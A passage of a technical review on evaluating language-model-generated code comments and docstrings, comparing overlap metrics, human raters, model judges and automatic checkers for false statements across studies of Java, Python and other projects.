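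Sarker and Ifty also measured how much scores change when a model learns the conventions of a set of projects. Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 31 on their Javadocs with no example in the prompt and 42 with one. After fine-tuning on Javadocs from the same ten-repository dataset, it scored 66, almost three times Codex's score, though few people would choose such a small model for difficult documentation.

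The best evidence against the comparison comes from another test of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders*, tested the same January 2024 release on a different set of Java methods, with no worked example and one-sentence references. Its BLEU score was 12.91, much lower than Codex's, whereas its score in the comparison was clearly higher than Codex's.

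### How far to trust the 69.7%

Classes made up a larger share of the sample than of the projects. Because the raters preferred the class comments, this raised the overall result. Weighting classes and methods by their real shares of the 23,850 Javadocs lowers it from 69.7% to about 67.5%.

The same issue matters more in the 2026 version, where classes make up a third of the 415 rated Javadocs. The raters considered 71.8% of the class comments equivalent or better, which implies 52% for methods. Since projects have many more methods than classes, a maintainer can expect a rate closer to 52% than to the reported 58.8%.

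Agreement between the two raters, both experienced engineers using the same scale, was moderate. In the 2024 version, the table of their separate scores shows the same rating for 499 of the 709 pairs (70.4%), although the paper's text gives 64.6%. The reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.55, which fits the higher figure. By either figure, the raters differed on roughly a third of the comments. In the 2026 version, kappa was 0.54, but only 3% of the disagreements were by more than one point.

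A more serious limit is that the raters, who had six and seven years of experience as software engineers, were the paper's authors and not maintainers of Spring or Guava. They also knew which comment was the original. An outsider can see that a comment no longer mentions the two-second default, but only someone who answers users' questions would know whether anybody relies on it. The raters looked at the code only when they thought they needed to, mainly to confirm the lowest and highest ratings, so they could have missed false statements in comments rated in the middle of the scale.

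The "better" ratings also have a weakness, because a generated comment could receive one for including more detail than the original, even if that detail was already visible in the code or, as in the Guava class, probably in a comment just below. Maintainers sometimes keep a comment short on purpose, because every extra sentence may need updating when the code changes.

Contamination is also possible. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, when all three projects had been public for years. The 2026 version uses only files created after the training cutoff, but a new file can contain old text if developers copy or move a class. Two of the printed examples carry version tags for Guava 23.1 and Spring 5.2.4, which came out in 2017 and 2020, though these examples may be left over from the 2024 sample. The model clearly didn't reproduce the Spring comment from memory, since its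 version omits nearly all of the content, but the near-identical interceptor comment is harder to judge.

The share of comments rated equivalent rose from 45.7% in the 2024 version to 58.8% in the 2026 version, though both versions evaluated GPT-3.5 Turbo. The difference must come from which Javadocs were chosen, how the comments were generated or how they were rated, which is a good reason to treat both figures as approximate.

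### Student raters and anonymous comments

Yang and colleagues removed one of these problems by hiding who had written each comment. They asked 36 students with more than three years of programming experience to rate comments on 357 Java methods from 1 to 5 for naturalness, consistency with the code and usefulness. Each method had its original human comment, six by language models and three by older specialized models. The table shows some of the results.

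| Writer of the comment | BLEU | Consistency | Usefulness | Average of all three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIT (older specialized model) | 22.54 | 3.28 | 3.44 | 3.36 |
| Human developers | – | 3.35 | 3.67 | 3.48 |
| StarCoder2 | 14.59 | 3.44 | 3.70 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.91 | 3.96 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.24 | 4.02 | 3.96 | 4.03 |

Raters scored the comments from all six language models higher on average than the human comments, and GPT-4 Turbo received the highest ratings but the lowest BLEU score. This supports the finding that generated comments can be better than the originals, and the raters here had no way of favoring either side.

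The comparison put the human writers at a disadvantage, though. The dataset keeps only the first sentence of each Javadoc, so it omits any defaults, exceptions or warnings that came later. Projects needed only 20 GitHub stars to qualify, which is far below the standard of Spring or Guava. The human comments came closest to GPT-4 Turbo's on usefulness, trailing by 0.29 points, compared with 0.67 on consistency. Students can check a sentence against the method in front of them, but they are less able to judge what information a user of the project would miss.

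Yang and colleagues also ran a classifier that detects mismatches between comments and code. It flagged 15% of the human comments and 0.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's. These percentages are not error rates, because the classifier was right only about 87% of the time on its own test data. It also compares each comment only with its method, so it may flag true statements about code elsewhere.

### Newer models on Python projects

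The largest recent repetition covers 6,932 functions from 12 established Python projects, including Django, matplotlib and scikit-learn. In *Context Matters*, Petrachini, França and Araújo (2026) removed each function's docstring and had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write a new one. For a sample of about 1,000 functions, a model judge (a language model that grades text) then ranked the original docstring and two new ones from best to worst. Both new docstrings came from one of the tested models, which was given the surrounding documentation for one and only the surrounding code for the other. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different company than the tested models.

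The original documentation ranked first in 51.5% to 53.4% of cases against GPT-4o mini, depending on how much of the file the model had seen, and in 42.4% to 47.1% against DeepSeek v3.2. Both ranges are above the one third expected by chance with three candidates. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the original ranked first in only 8.1% to 9.6% of cases.

The gap is large for models of roughly the same price class, and none of the three is among the strongest available now. Wordiness may explain part of it. The judge criticized wordiness in 54% of its explanations, and Gemini wrote the shortest docstrings of the three, with a median of 312 characters when it saw only the function. DeepSeek's median was 1,029, and the human originals' was 94. But wordiness can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek did better against the originals than GPT-4o mini, whose docstrings were just over half as long.

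Longer original docstrings were more often judged better than the generated ones. The originals judged better than those from GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek had a median length of about 160 characters, and those judged better than Gemini's had a median of 257 or more. One of these originals explained that the function does nothing when both possible positions for a label are equally free, which both generated docstrings omitted. A model is therefore most likely to improve a docstring that is only a line or so long, and most likely to lose information where a maintainer has already documented the special cases.

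A generated docstring can be better than the original, as one property in the requests library shows. The original docstring reads "The apparent encoding, provided by the chardet library". When DeepSeek could see the documentation in the rest of the file, it added that the library falls back on this guess when no encoding is set, which is true, useful and not visible in the function itself. Without the surrounding documentation, DeepSeek speculated about web headers and memory use, and the judge ranked that version last.

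The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Petrachini and colleagues told the judge to treat the function's code as the main evidence and to penalize claims that the code did not support. This is a sensible guard against invented details, but it could also penalize a maintainer's docstring for explaining why a function exists or what went wrong in an earlier release. The human ratings did not provide a firm standard for checking the judge. Two of the researchers ranked 20 sets of docstrings without knowing their origin. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each agreed more with the judge than with the other.

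All the functions were also public before the models' training cutoff. The researchers point out that the generated docstrings were about six times as long as the originals, so the models were not simply reciting them. A model could still have learned a fact from the original docstring and reworded it.

This concern has grown with some newer models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build whole programs from specifications and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the resulting code also appeared in the public original. The highest figure for Claude Fable 5 was 98%, which is hard to explain except by memorization, while the highest for GPT-5.6 Sol was 14%. The benchmark measured code, not documentation, but docstrings and Javadocs are in the same files. Regeneration tests of current models should therefore use functions written after the models' training data ended.

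### Other languages, and the missing maintainers

There is less evidence for other languages. Atif, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *CelloAI Benchmarks*, regenerated comments for C++ code from ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. Most of the newer models included nearly every required entry for function parameters and return values. On a scale where 1 is identical, similarity in meaning to the experts' comments was 0.57 for a model with 8 billion parameters and at most 0.62 for one about 15 times its size. So even a small model can fill in the template, and a much larger one matches the experts' comments only slightly better. The score doesn't distinguish missing physics from different wording.

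In *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, Diggs, Doyle and colleagues (2024) studied comments generated for code in much older languages: assembly and MUMPS, a 1960s language that some hospital systems still use. They found the comments generally complete, useful and free of invented content compared with the reference comments, though assembly caused difficulties. As in the Java studies, no automatic measure closely tracked comment quality.

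None of these studies had a project's maintainers compare its existing documentation with a regenerated version. In the closest study, *CIAO* (2026), 22 developers each reviewed architecture documentation that a model had generated from one of their own repositories, and 15 of them had written or maintained documentation for that repository. The developers judged whether the new text was valuable, comprehensible and accurate, but not whether it could replace a page that users already rely on.

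A project's maintainers can answer that question for their own code with a small test. Someone who knows the code can hide a few dozen recent docstrings, regenerate them with the model being considered, and list every fact that disappeared or became false. Such a list would have included the missing two-second default in Spring, and it would be more useful to a maintainer than a rating from 1 to 4.

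## Choosing between text overlap, human raters and model judges

Maintainers can list every missing or false fact by hand for a few dozen docstrings, but they can't do this for thousands or repeat it for every new model. Most evaluations therefore reduce quality to a score, which can come from a formula that compares the new text with a reference text, from human raters, or from a model judge.

### Overlap and similarity scores

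An overlap score such as BLEU is quick to compute and gives the same result every time, so anyone can repeat a comparison after changing the prompt. Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, used ratings from 226 people to find out how large a score difference must be to indicate better text. When two systems scored less than 2 points apart, the higher score did not reliably indicate better text. For differences of 2 to 5 points, METEOR and chrF (which compares sequences of characters) became highly reliable, but corpus BLEU, which pools the matches from a whole test set into one score, remained unreliable. Khan and Uddin averaged the scores of individual comments instead, so the finding about corpus BLEU may not apply to Codex's lead over CoTexT.

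These thresholds concern averages over many comments, and an overlap score is a weak guide to the quality of a single comment. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) compared various scorers with two sets of human ratings, one of a comment's overall quality and the other of its similarity to the reference text. The table gives some of the Spearman's correlations. The embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words.

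| Scorer | Correlation with quality | Correlation with similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Embedding model (voyage-code-3) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Claude as judge, with the reference | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Claude as judge, without the reference | 0.46 | 0.61 |

METEOR measures similarity to a reference comment fairly well, but similarity is a poor stand-in for quality. Codex's comments lost points for correct rewording and useful additions. Mastropaolo (2023) points out in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* that the reference itself may be poor or outdated, in which case even correcting an error lowers the score.

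In Sun, Miao and colleagues (2024), *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, overlap scores got the order of the models backwards. Fifteen volunteers rated comments on 50 functions each in Java, Python and C from 1 to 5. For each function they saw the code, the original comment and four generated ones, mixed together without labels. These are the Java averages:

| Writer of the comment | BLEU | BERTScore | SIDE | GPT-4 as judge | People |
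|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers | – | – | 86.15 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| StarChat-β | 18.95 | 88.69 | 80.46 | 2.50 | 3.18 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 13.00 | 87.94 | 46.62 | 3.64 | 3.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.49 | 87.73 | 62.04 | 3.82 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4 | 9.46 | 86.72 | 36.12 | 4.50 | 4.17 |

BLEU and the embedding-based BERTScore both ranked the four models in exactly the reverse order of the volunteers' ratings. In Python and C, too, the model with the highest BLEU score had the lowest human rating, and the one with the lowest BLEU score had the highest. Four models is a small sample, but the pattern matches the negative correlation between BLEU and human ratings in the newer study of Spring and Guava.

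Mastropaolo's SIDE metric avoids the need for a reference by comparing the comment directly with the code. It did no better here, and gave GPT-4's comments the lowest score. BERTScore also varied too little to be of much use for finding bad comments, with all its averages across the three languages falling between 86 and 89. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had people label 12,500 generated comments in five languages, and found that scores of this type often failed to distinguish correct comments from incorrect ones or even from random noise.

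Overlap and embedding metrics do better in some other studies, probably because the comments being scored were worse. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?*, found correlations with human ratings of 0.48 to 0.64 for versions of BLEU. But the comments came from five older models, one of which described a method as "unmarks one create particular token data data data set for request". Nearly any metric can distinguish that from a proper sentence. The quality ratings that Robinson and Kummerfeld used also cover systems from 2020 or earlier. Wu and colleagues also pooled several models' comments, whereas Sun and colleagues calculated correlations within each model's output, where quality varies less. The results on newer text are the better guide for current models.

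### Human ratings

People can recognize a correct comment even when its wording is unfamiliar, and they can check it against the code. Every other scorer is judged against their ratings, but those ratings depend a good deal on the instructions and on what the raters see.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, needed reliable ratings to test model judges against. They considered using the ratings from Roy and colleagues, but agreement on whether a comment covered the necessary content was only about 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Instead, they had nine people with master's degrees in computing rate 1,163 comments on long Java and Python functions, with three people rating each comment. The instructions defined each score. A comment got 5 for understandability if it was easy to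 read without special knowledge, and 3 if only developers with experience of that system would find it easy.

Agreement on content rose to 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. Crupi and colleagues credit the guidelines, though the raters' similar training probably helped too.

Raters often disagree, even with good guidelines. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalyzed these ratings and found that all three raters gave the same content score to 51% of the Java comments and 32% of the Python ones. In another dataset, six people rated how well commit messages described the changes and agreed unanimously on only 8.5% of them. Researchers usually reduce such ratings to a median or an average. But a docstring rated 2, 3 and 5 has the same median as one rated 3 by all three people, and the first deserves a second look because the person who gave it a 2 may have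 noticed an error.

The wording of a scale can also favor one kind of writer. Crupi and colleagues defined content adequacy as how fully a comment summarizes the information that can be inferred from the code. On this scale, the original developers' Java comments averaged 2.97 and GPT-4-turbo's 4.68. Explaining why a function exists doesn't raise a comment's score, because the reason isn't in the code. Comments that assume knowledge of the field also lose points on the understandability scale, where the developers' comments scored 3.71 and GPT-4-turbo's 4.82. The two were level on conciseness. The results show that GPT-4-turbo describes code thoroughly and readably, but not that a project should replace its existing comments.

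The volunteers in the study by Sun and colleagues also rated most of the generated comments above the originals. The originals averaged 3.19 in Java, 3.56 in Python and 3.05 in C, while GPT-4's comments averaged 4.17, 4.06 and 4.25. However, the Java and Python originals were shortened comments from CodeSearchNet, as in the student ratings that Yang and colleagues collected, and 14 of the 15 volunteers were undergraduate or master's students.

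Raters who see only the new text and the code can catch contradictions, but they can't tell that a fact is missing if it appears in neither. Because Guelman and colleagues' raters also had the original, they noticed that the new version of a Spring comment omitted the two-second default. Showing raters the original also makes it the standard, even where it is wrong or padded. Removing the labels that identify the human text, as Sun and colleagues did, prevents raters from favoring it but still lets them see what each version omits. This arrangement is best for a project that is considering replacing its documentation, especially if the raters know the software well enough to tell which omissions matter.

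The main drawback of human ratings is the labor, which has to be repeated for each new model or prompt. If all 15 volunteers rated every comment, as the description of the averages suggests, Sun and colleagues needed 11,250 ratings to cover 150 functions. Crupi and colleagues needed 3,489 assessments with three scores each, or almost 390 assessments per person.

### Model judges

A model judge gets roughly the same instructions as a human rater. Sun and colleagues gave each judge the code and the comments, explained that a good comment is accurate, natural, concise and quick to understand, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Of all the automatic methods, GPT-4 gave ratings that correlated best with those of the human volunteers. For most sources of comments, that correlation was between 0.28 and 0.65, while the overlap and similarity scores mostly had weak or negative correlations with the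 volunteers' ratings.

In the Java table, GPT-4 also exaggerated the differences. It rated its own comments higher than the volunteers did and the originals lower, which widened the gap from about 1 point to 1.7. A model judge can therefore rank writers correctly but still mislead readers about how much they differ.

The prompt matters less than one might expect, and averaging repeated scores seems to be a better use of money than assigning the model a role. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to play a code reviewer, the code's original author, an editor or a systems analyst. Without a reference text, the four roles' average correlations with human ratings were all between 0.80 and 0.82. With an older model, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.68 when the prompt asked for an explanation after the score, and rose to 0.78 when three rounds of scores were averaged.

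Crupi and colleagues tested five judges against their nine raters. The table shows agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with Java first and Python second. The last three columns compare each judge with the median of the human ratings.

| Quality | Among people | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.17 | −0.11 / −0.10 |
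| Conciseness | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.36 | −0.23 / −0.37 | −0.40 / −0.10 |
| Understandability | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.25 | −0.02 / 0.03 |

The two smaller CodeLlama models were no better than the largest. They gave nearly every comment a 4 for content, so their scores hardly distinguished one comment from another. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked the writers sensibly but greatly overrated the weakest one's Java comments, by an average of 1.59 points. GPT-4-turbo overrated the same comments by 0.63 points and its own by only 0.13. Because it overrated the worst text most, its average score would make a poor writer look better than it was.

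To spot a false comment, a judge also has to work out what the code does. In the other half of the study, the judges had to decide whether code was correct, and GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the faulty Java functions. Wu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in judging comments. A method named `poln` calls two other methods, `po` and `pln`, whose code was not in the prompt. ChatGPT wrote that `poln` converts an object to text and "prints it followed by a newline character", and the judge gave this comment full marks for consistency with the code. The comment may well be true, but the judge could only have guessed that from the method names, as ChatGPT presumably did.

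Newer judges don't seem to have solved the problem. He et al. compared each rater with the rest of their panel, which gives a fairer human baseline. GPT-4-turbo scored below this baseline on all three qualities in both languages. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems of cooperating agents did not consistently improve on the original judges. However, this kind of test would penalize a judge for noticing an error that all the raters had missed.

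He and colleagues also explain why a model judge can seem better than human raters on the comments those raters dispute most. A comment counts as disputed because those particular raters disagreed about it, so each of them looks inconsistent and any outsider looks good by comparison. GPT-4-turbo appeared to have this advantage on content adequacy, but so did a human rater when the researchers put one in the judge's place.

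Combining several judging methods helps somewhat. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, built SWE-Judge, which uses ten human-rated examples to choose a combination from five assessment methods. It correlated better with the content ratings from Roy and colleagues than any other automatic scorer in the comparison. But its agreement with individual raters, measured by kappa, was only 0.05, compared with 0.16 among the raters themselves. On bug fixes, which are less a matter of opinion than the quality of a comment, its agreement with raters was 0.67, compared with an average of 0.60 between pairs of raters.

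### Biases of model judges

Katzy and colleagues review research showing that model judges tend to favor text from their own model family, and that candidate order and prompt wording can change the result. Crupi and colleagues avoided order effects by showing each judge one comment at a time.

Evidence is mixed on whether model judges favor their own code comments. Robinson and Kummerfeld had Claude rate comments it had written, and it gave 92.7% of them the highest score. No people rated those comments, so they may have been good, but a judge that gives nearly everything full marks can't help anyone improve the text. In the same study, the GPT judge ranked the systems that used GPT-4 last. Crupi and colleagues ran a better test by subtracting the human ratings before looking for favoritism, and they found none in GPT-4-turbo's ratings of comments. Their result covers only one model from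 2023, so using a judge from another model family is still an easy precaution.

Robinson and Kummerfeld found that model judges showed almost no bias toward longer comments when scoring short ones, although judges in other fields often favor longer answers. The judges had trouble separating one quality from another. Claude's scores had about the same correlation with human ratings of adequacy (0.59 to 0.60) whether it was prompted to rate accuracy, adequacy or conciseness. When the prompt was about conciseness, its output criticized incorrect information. Separate scores for many qualities may therefore reflect little more than one overall impression.

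Model judges may be more reliable when asked a narrower question. *RepoSummary* (2025) presents a system for documenting whole repositories, and its judge counted how many features from the human-written documentation also appeared in the generated version. It reports correlations with human scores of 0.59 to 0.84. The documents are too different for a direct comparison with the studies of single comments, but checking whether a feature is present depends less on taste than assigning a grade does.

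### A score from four judges

Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, show how much can go wrong when judges' ratings are converted into a published score. They had eight models write tutorials for PyMedPhys, an open-source library for medical physics. Four judges rated each chapter from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, and a series of formulas turned the ratings into a final score. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.68, and Llama 4 Scout came last with 2.70.

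Both the models that wrote the documentation and the models that judged it came from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Including a judge from each family limits the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own family but doesn't remove it. The published results don't separate the judges' scores, so readers can't check whether the Gemini judge favored Gemini. The comparison was also uneven, since it included one of Google's largest models of the time and two of OpenAI's smallest.

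The length of the sections has a surprisingly large effect. After weighting the ratings and converting them to a scale from 0 to 1, Ghrab and colleagues multiply the result by a number that depends on the average words per section:

| Words per section | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.7 |
| 50 to 99 | 0.8 |
| 100 to 199 | 1.2 |
| 200 to 299 | 1.0 |
| 300 or more | 0.9 |

Suppose two chapters both have a weighted score of 0.75, but one averages 99 words per section and the other 100. The first scores 3.4 out of 5 and the second 4.6. This 1.2-point difference is more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Any chapter of medium length with a weighted score above about 0.83 gets more than 5 out of 5.

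The formula for fabricated content, which the paper calls hallucination, has a more basic problem. The text treats a high rating as good: Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 3.52, has "moderate-to-low" hallucination, while GPT-4.1 nano, with 1.23, has significant factual drift. The formula does the opposite. It converts the rating *h* into

0.05 × 2 × (1 − (*h* − 1)/4)

and adds the result to the weighted score. Gemini gains 0.037 and GPT-4.1 nano gains 0.094, so the model with the worse record on facts gets the larger bonus.

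A missing minus sign is the most likely explanation. If the criteria within each group have equal weights, adding the term gives GPT-4.1 nano about 0.75 before the length adjustment. Its published score of 3.15 would then require a multiplier of about 0.72, which is close to the one for very short sections, although Ghrab and colleagues describe the model's text as too dense. Subtracting the term gives 0.56 and a multiplier of 0.96, which fits that description much better. But even with the sign corrected, a model with the worst possible rating for fabricated content would lose only 0.4 points before the length adjustment, which is a strangely small penalty for medical software.

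Ghrab and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, and they call the lack of expert review a key limitation. They cite agreement among the judges as evidence of reliability, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The simple average of the nine ratings produces almost the same ranking as the final score. Gemini's lead over the other models therefore doesn't depend on the faulty formula, though the decimals in 4.68 and 2.70 mean very little.

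### A rule for combining scorers

Robinson and Kummerfeld recommend using embeddings and a model judge together during development, and human raters for the final evaluation. The cost of a judge is rarely an obstacle. At their 2025 prices, scoring all 23,850 Javadocs from the original study of Spring and Guava would have cost about $570 with Claude and five cents with embeddings. For a mature project, the rule could look like this:

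1. Run an overlap or embedding score on everything, but only to find texts that differ a lot from the originals. A low score is a reason to read the text, not to reject it. Never choose a model because it leads by a point or two.
2. Use a judge from a different family than the writer. Show it one text at a time, together with the code and the original, and ask narrow questions, such as which facts from the original are missing. Average at least three runs.
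3. Before relying on the judge, have two people who know the project rate about 50 of the same texts independently. If the judge agrees with each of them clearly less than they agree with each other, use it only to decide what they should read first.
4. Have people read every text on which the scorers disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential, because a false statement in fluent prose can get a good score from both the formula and the judge.

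## Checking generated statements against the code

To find a false statement in fluent documentation, a reviewer has to compare each sentence with the code, and often with other functions that the code calls. In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) had Java experts check generated summaries of short pieces of code, which took 30 minutes or more per summary on average. Automatic checkers can save some of that time, but they miss many errors and raise false alarms.

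### Error rates in generated and human documentation

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, counted a comment as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement, instead of rating its quality on a scale. Three models wrote comments for 180 public methods from open-source Java projects, and one researcher compared all 540 comments with the code, the methods it called and the original human comments. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, as were a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and about 18% of GPT-4's. These rates are approximate because a second researcher also labeled some of the comments, and after discussion the two kept only 87% of the first researcher's labels for those comments.

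In the study by Maharaj and colleagues, seven open models wrote 411 detailed summaries of Java code. Only 3% of the 9,933 descriptions of variables, methods and other code elements were false, but each summary contained about 24 descriptions on average, so 31.6% of the summaries had at least one false description. Asking for less detail should therefore reduce the share of summaries that contain an error.

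The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer evidence comes from related tasks. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models including o3 and Grok 4 answered 15 questions about code, and on average 58.3% of a model's answers contained false or invented information. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model generated statements of what software does from its code. Human reviewers rejected 7 of 114 statements because the software did not implement what they described. For Mattermost, an open-source project, they rejected 1 of 56. The tasks are too different to give a single error rate for newer models, but the results show that false statements remain a problem.

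Human-written documentation has errors too. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) ran a checker on 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular, active projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. They confirmed by hand that the documentation conflicted with the code in 211 cases (11%). The true rate is probably higher, because they did not examine the functions that the checker had passed. Guelman and colleagues had to replace 6% of the original Javadocs from Spring and Guava. GPT-4's 18% comes from different functions and a stricter count, so these figures can't be used to measure how much worse it was than human developers. Still, because existing documentation contains errors, a project shouldn't assume its own is correct when checking a model's against it.

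### Kinds of error

In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors in 300 summaries that Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini generated for Python and Java functions. They counted an error only if at least two of three annotators had marked it, and found 384, or about 1.3 per summary. The table shows the share of each kind, except for the remaining 3%, which were mostly repetition. The example of wrong behavior comes from Kang and colleagues.

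| Error | Share | Code | Generated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 14% | A helper function named `should_remove` | Calls the helper `should_exclude` |
| Wrong type | 15% | `package = return_package()`, which returns a module object | The function returns the package's name as a string |
| Wrong behavior | 35% | `if (a <= 0.0) { ret = Double.NaN; }` | The method throws a `MathException` if `a` is not positive |
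| Irrelevant or unverifiable claim | 33% | `make_aware(dt, timezone=timezone.utc)` | UTC is the standard by which the world regulates clocks |

Wrong types and wrong behavior are technical inaccuracies. A programmer who believed the statement about `MathException` might write code to handle an error that never occurs. A wrong name can amount to fabricated content. One comment that Kang and colleagues examined referred readers to an `addOption` method that did not exist in the relevant classes.

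Not all of the 384 errors are false statements. In the last group, the sentence about UTC is true but doesn't belong in that function's documentation. Other claims in the group, such as one that a function is particularly useful in web crawlers, may be true or false. Even the example of wrong behavior printed in *ReFEree* is doubtful. The annotators rejected a sentence saying that Python's `inspect.getfullargspec` retrieves a function's full argument specification, which it does.

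Maharaj and colleagues attributed 52.1% of the errors in their data to complex code, such as long conditions or several calls in one expression, and another 13.2% to reliance on names. One method named `getJobID` only returns −1, but the model described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job. Shen and colleagues had deliberately produced similar errors by giving functions misleading names.

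### Splitting a summary into claims

The simplest check is to give a model the code and the summary and ask whether the summary is correct. When Maharaj and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, its F1 score was only 0.28. F1 combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of errors caught). The score here is an average over correct and incorrect summaries.

Their own method checks one code element at a time. A parser lists the names in the code, a model lists the code elements mentioned in the summary, and a program matches the two lists. The method flags any element with no match in the code. For each match, the model reads only the sentences about that element and decides whether they are correct. This raised GPT-4o's F1 score to 0.73. The method would catch the invented `addOption`, but it also flags correct details that go beyond the code shown.

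Bae and colleagues extended the check to code outside the documented function. Their method, ReFEree, has five steps:

1. Parse the repository and map which functions, classes and variables depend on which others.
2. Retrieve the definition of each one that the documented function uses directly, or an entry from the library's documentation if the definition is outside the project.
3. Split the summary into sentences.
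4. Give a model each sentence with the code and the retrieved definitions, and ask separately about each of the four kinds of error.
5. Divide the number of checks passed by the total number of checks.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the checker, 93% of the answers in step 4 matched the reference labels in both Python and Java. The average correlation between the final scores and human ratings was 0.46 in Python and 0.48 in Java, compared with 0.40 and 0.41 for G-Eval, a general method for using models as judges. Without the retrieved definitions, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.44. Checking each summary cost about $0.004.

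A five-sentence summary goes through 20 checks. If the 93% accuracy also held for correct sentences, 7% of those answers would be wrong, and even a flawless summary would receive an average of 1.4 false alarms. ChatGPT wrote all 2,055 test summaries under instructions to include at least one false sentence, because ordinary summaries contained too few errors of some kinds. Bae and colleagues modeled the planted errors on real ones, but the planted errors may still be easier to find. They report accuracy but not the share of errors caught.

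The list of failed sentences is more useful to a maintainer than the final score. A summary that fails one check out of 20 still scores 0.95, even if the false sentence is the one readers most depend on.

### Turning a claim into a test

A claim about behavior can be checked by running the code. In the study by Kang and colleagues, one generated comment described a method as returning null if it did not recognize a column key. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the comment, the method's signature, the class's constructors and some existing tests, but left out the method's code so that it could not influence the result. The model first restated the claim as a condition (the column key is not recognized) and an expected outcome (the method returns null). It then wrote tests that called the method with an unknown key. The method threw an exception instead of returning null, so the tests failed and showed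 which claim was wrong.

The score for a comment is the number of tests passed minus *w* times the number failed. Kang and colleagues set *w* to 100 in their main experiments, so a single failure outweighs dozens of passes. This heavy penalty makes sense because one false statement makes a comment inaccurate. The score ignores tests that do not compile.

The method was tried on 141 comments written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also wrote the tests. Rejecting comments below a chosen score removed 46% of the inaccurate ones and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If 33 of 100 comments were inaccurate, the filter would reject 15 of them and 19 of the 67 accurate ones. Of the 66 comments left, 18 would be inaccurate, so the error rate would fall only from 33% to 27%. The 46% figure excludes errors about intent and references to things that don't exist, which the method was not designed to catch.

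This is weak, but it was better than the alternatives at the time. Kang and colleagues also tried nine existing measures on the same comments, including BLEU, specialized checkers and asking the model directly. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

Some false alarms came from the tests themselves. One test needed a file that did not exist. In another case, the comment only marked a method as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. The model generated the unsupported claim that calling the method would have no effect, and the test of that claim failed.

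*CASCADE* (2026) addresses this weakness by having a model write a second implementation from the documentation as well as the tests. If the second implementation passes a test that the project's code fails, the test is presumably less likely to be wrong. On real inconsistencies, the tool's precision was 0.88 and its specificity 0.97, so it raised false alarms for only 3% of the consistent examples. It also found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in widely used open-source projects, and maintainers fixed 10 of them. These fixes are better evidence than a benchmark score because people who know the code judged the inconsistencies to be real.

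### Comparing documentation with recorded behavior

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) starts from the code instead of the documentation. It uses EvoSuite to generate tests that record what a method currently returns, then has a language model decide whether each recorded result agrees with the documentation.

In one example, the documentation describes a method that extracts the package name from a class name. Given "line.separator", the method should return "line", but a bug makes it return "ine". EvoSuite records this output in a test that asserts the result is "ine". The model judges five times whether this test matches the documentation, then does the same for a reversed test, which asserts that the result is not "ine". If it interprets the documentation correctly, it should reject the original test and accept the reversed one. The ten answers combine into a score from −1 (inconsistent)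 to 1 (consistent), and a score of −0.1 or lower raises an alarm.

The evaluation of METAMON used GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation from five Java projects. In half of the pairs, the test recorded the effect of a bug that the researchers had inserted into the code. For every 100 real inconsistencies, METAMON found 48 (recall 0.48) and raised about 19 false alarms (precision 0.72). A stricter threshold of −0.4 reduced the false alarms to about 2, but also reduced the number of inconsistencies found to 20.

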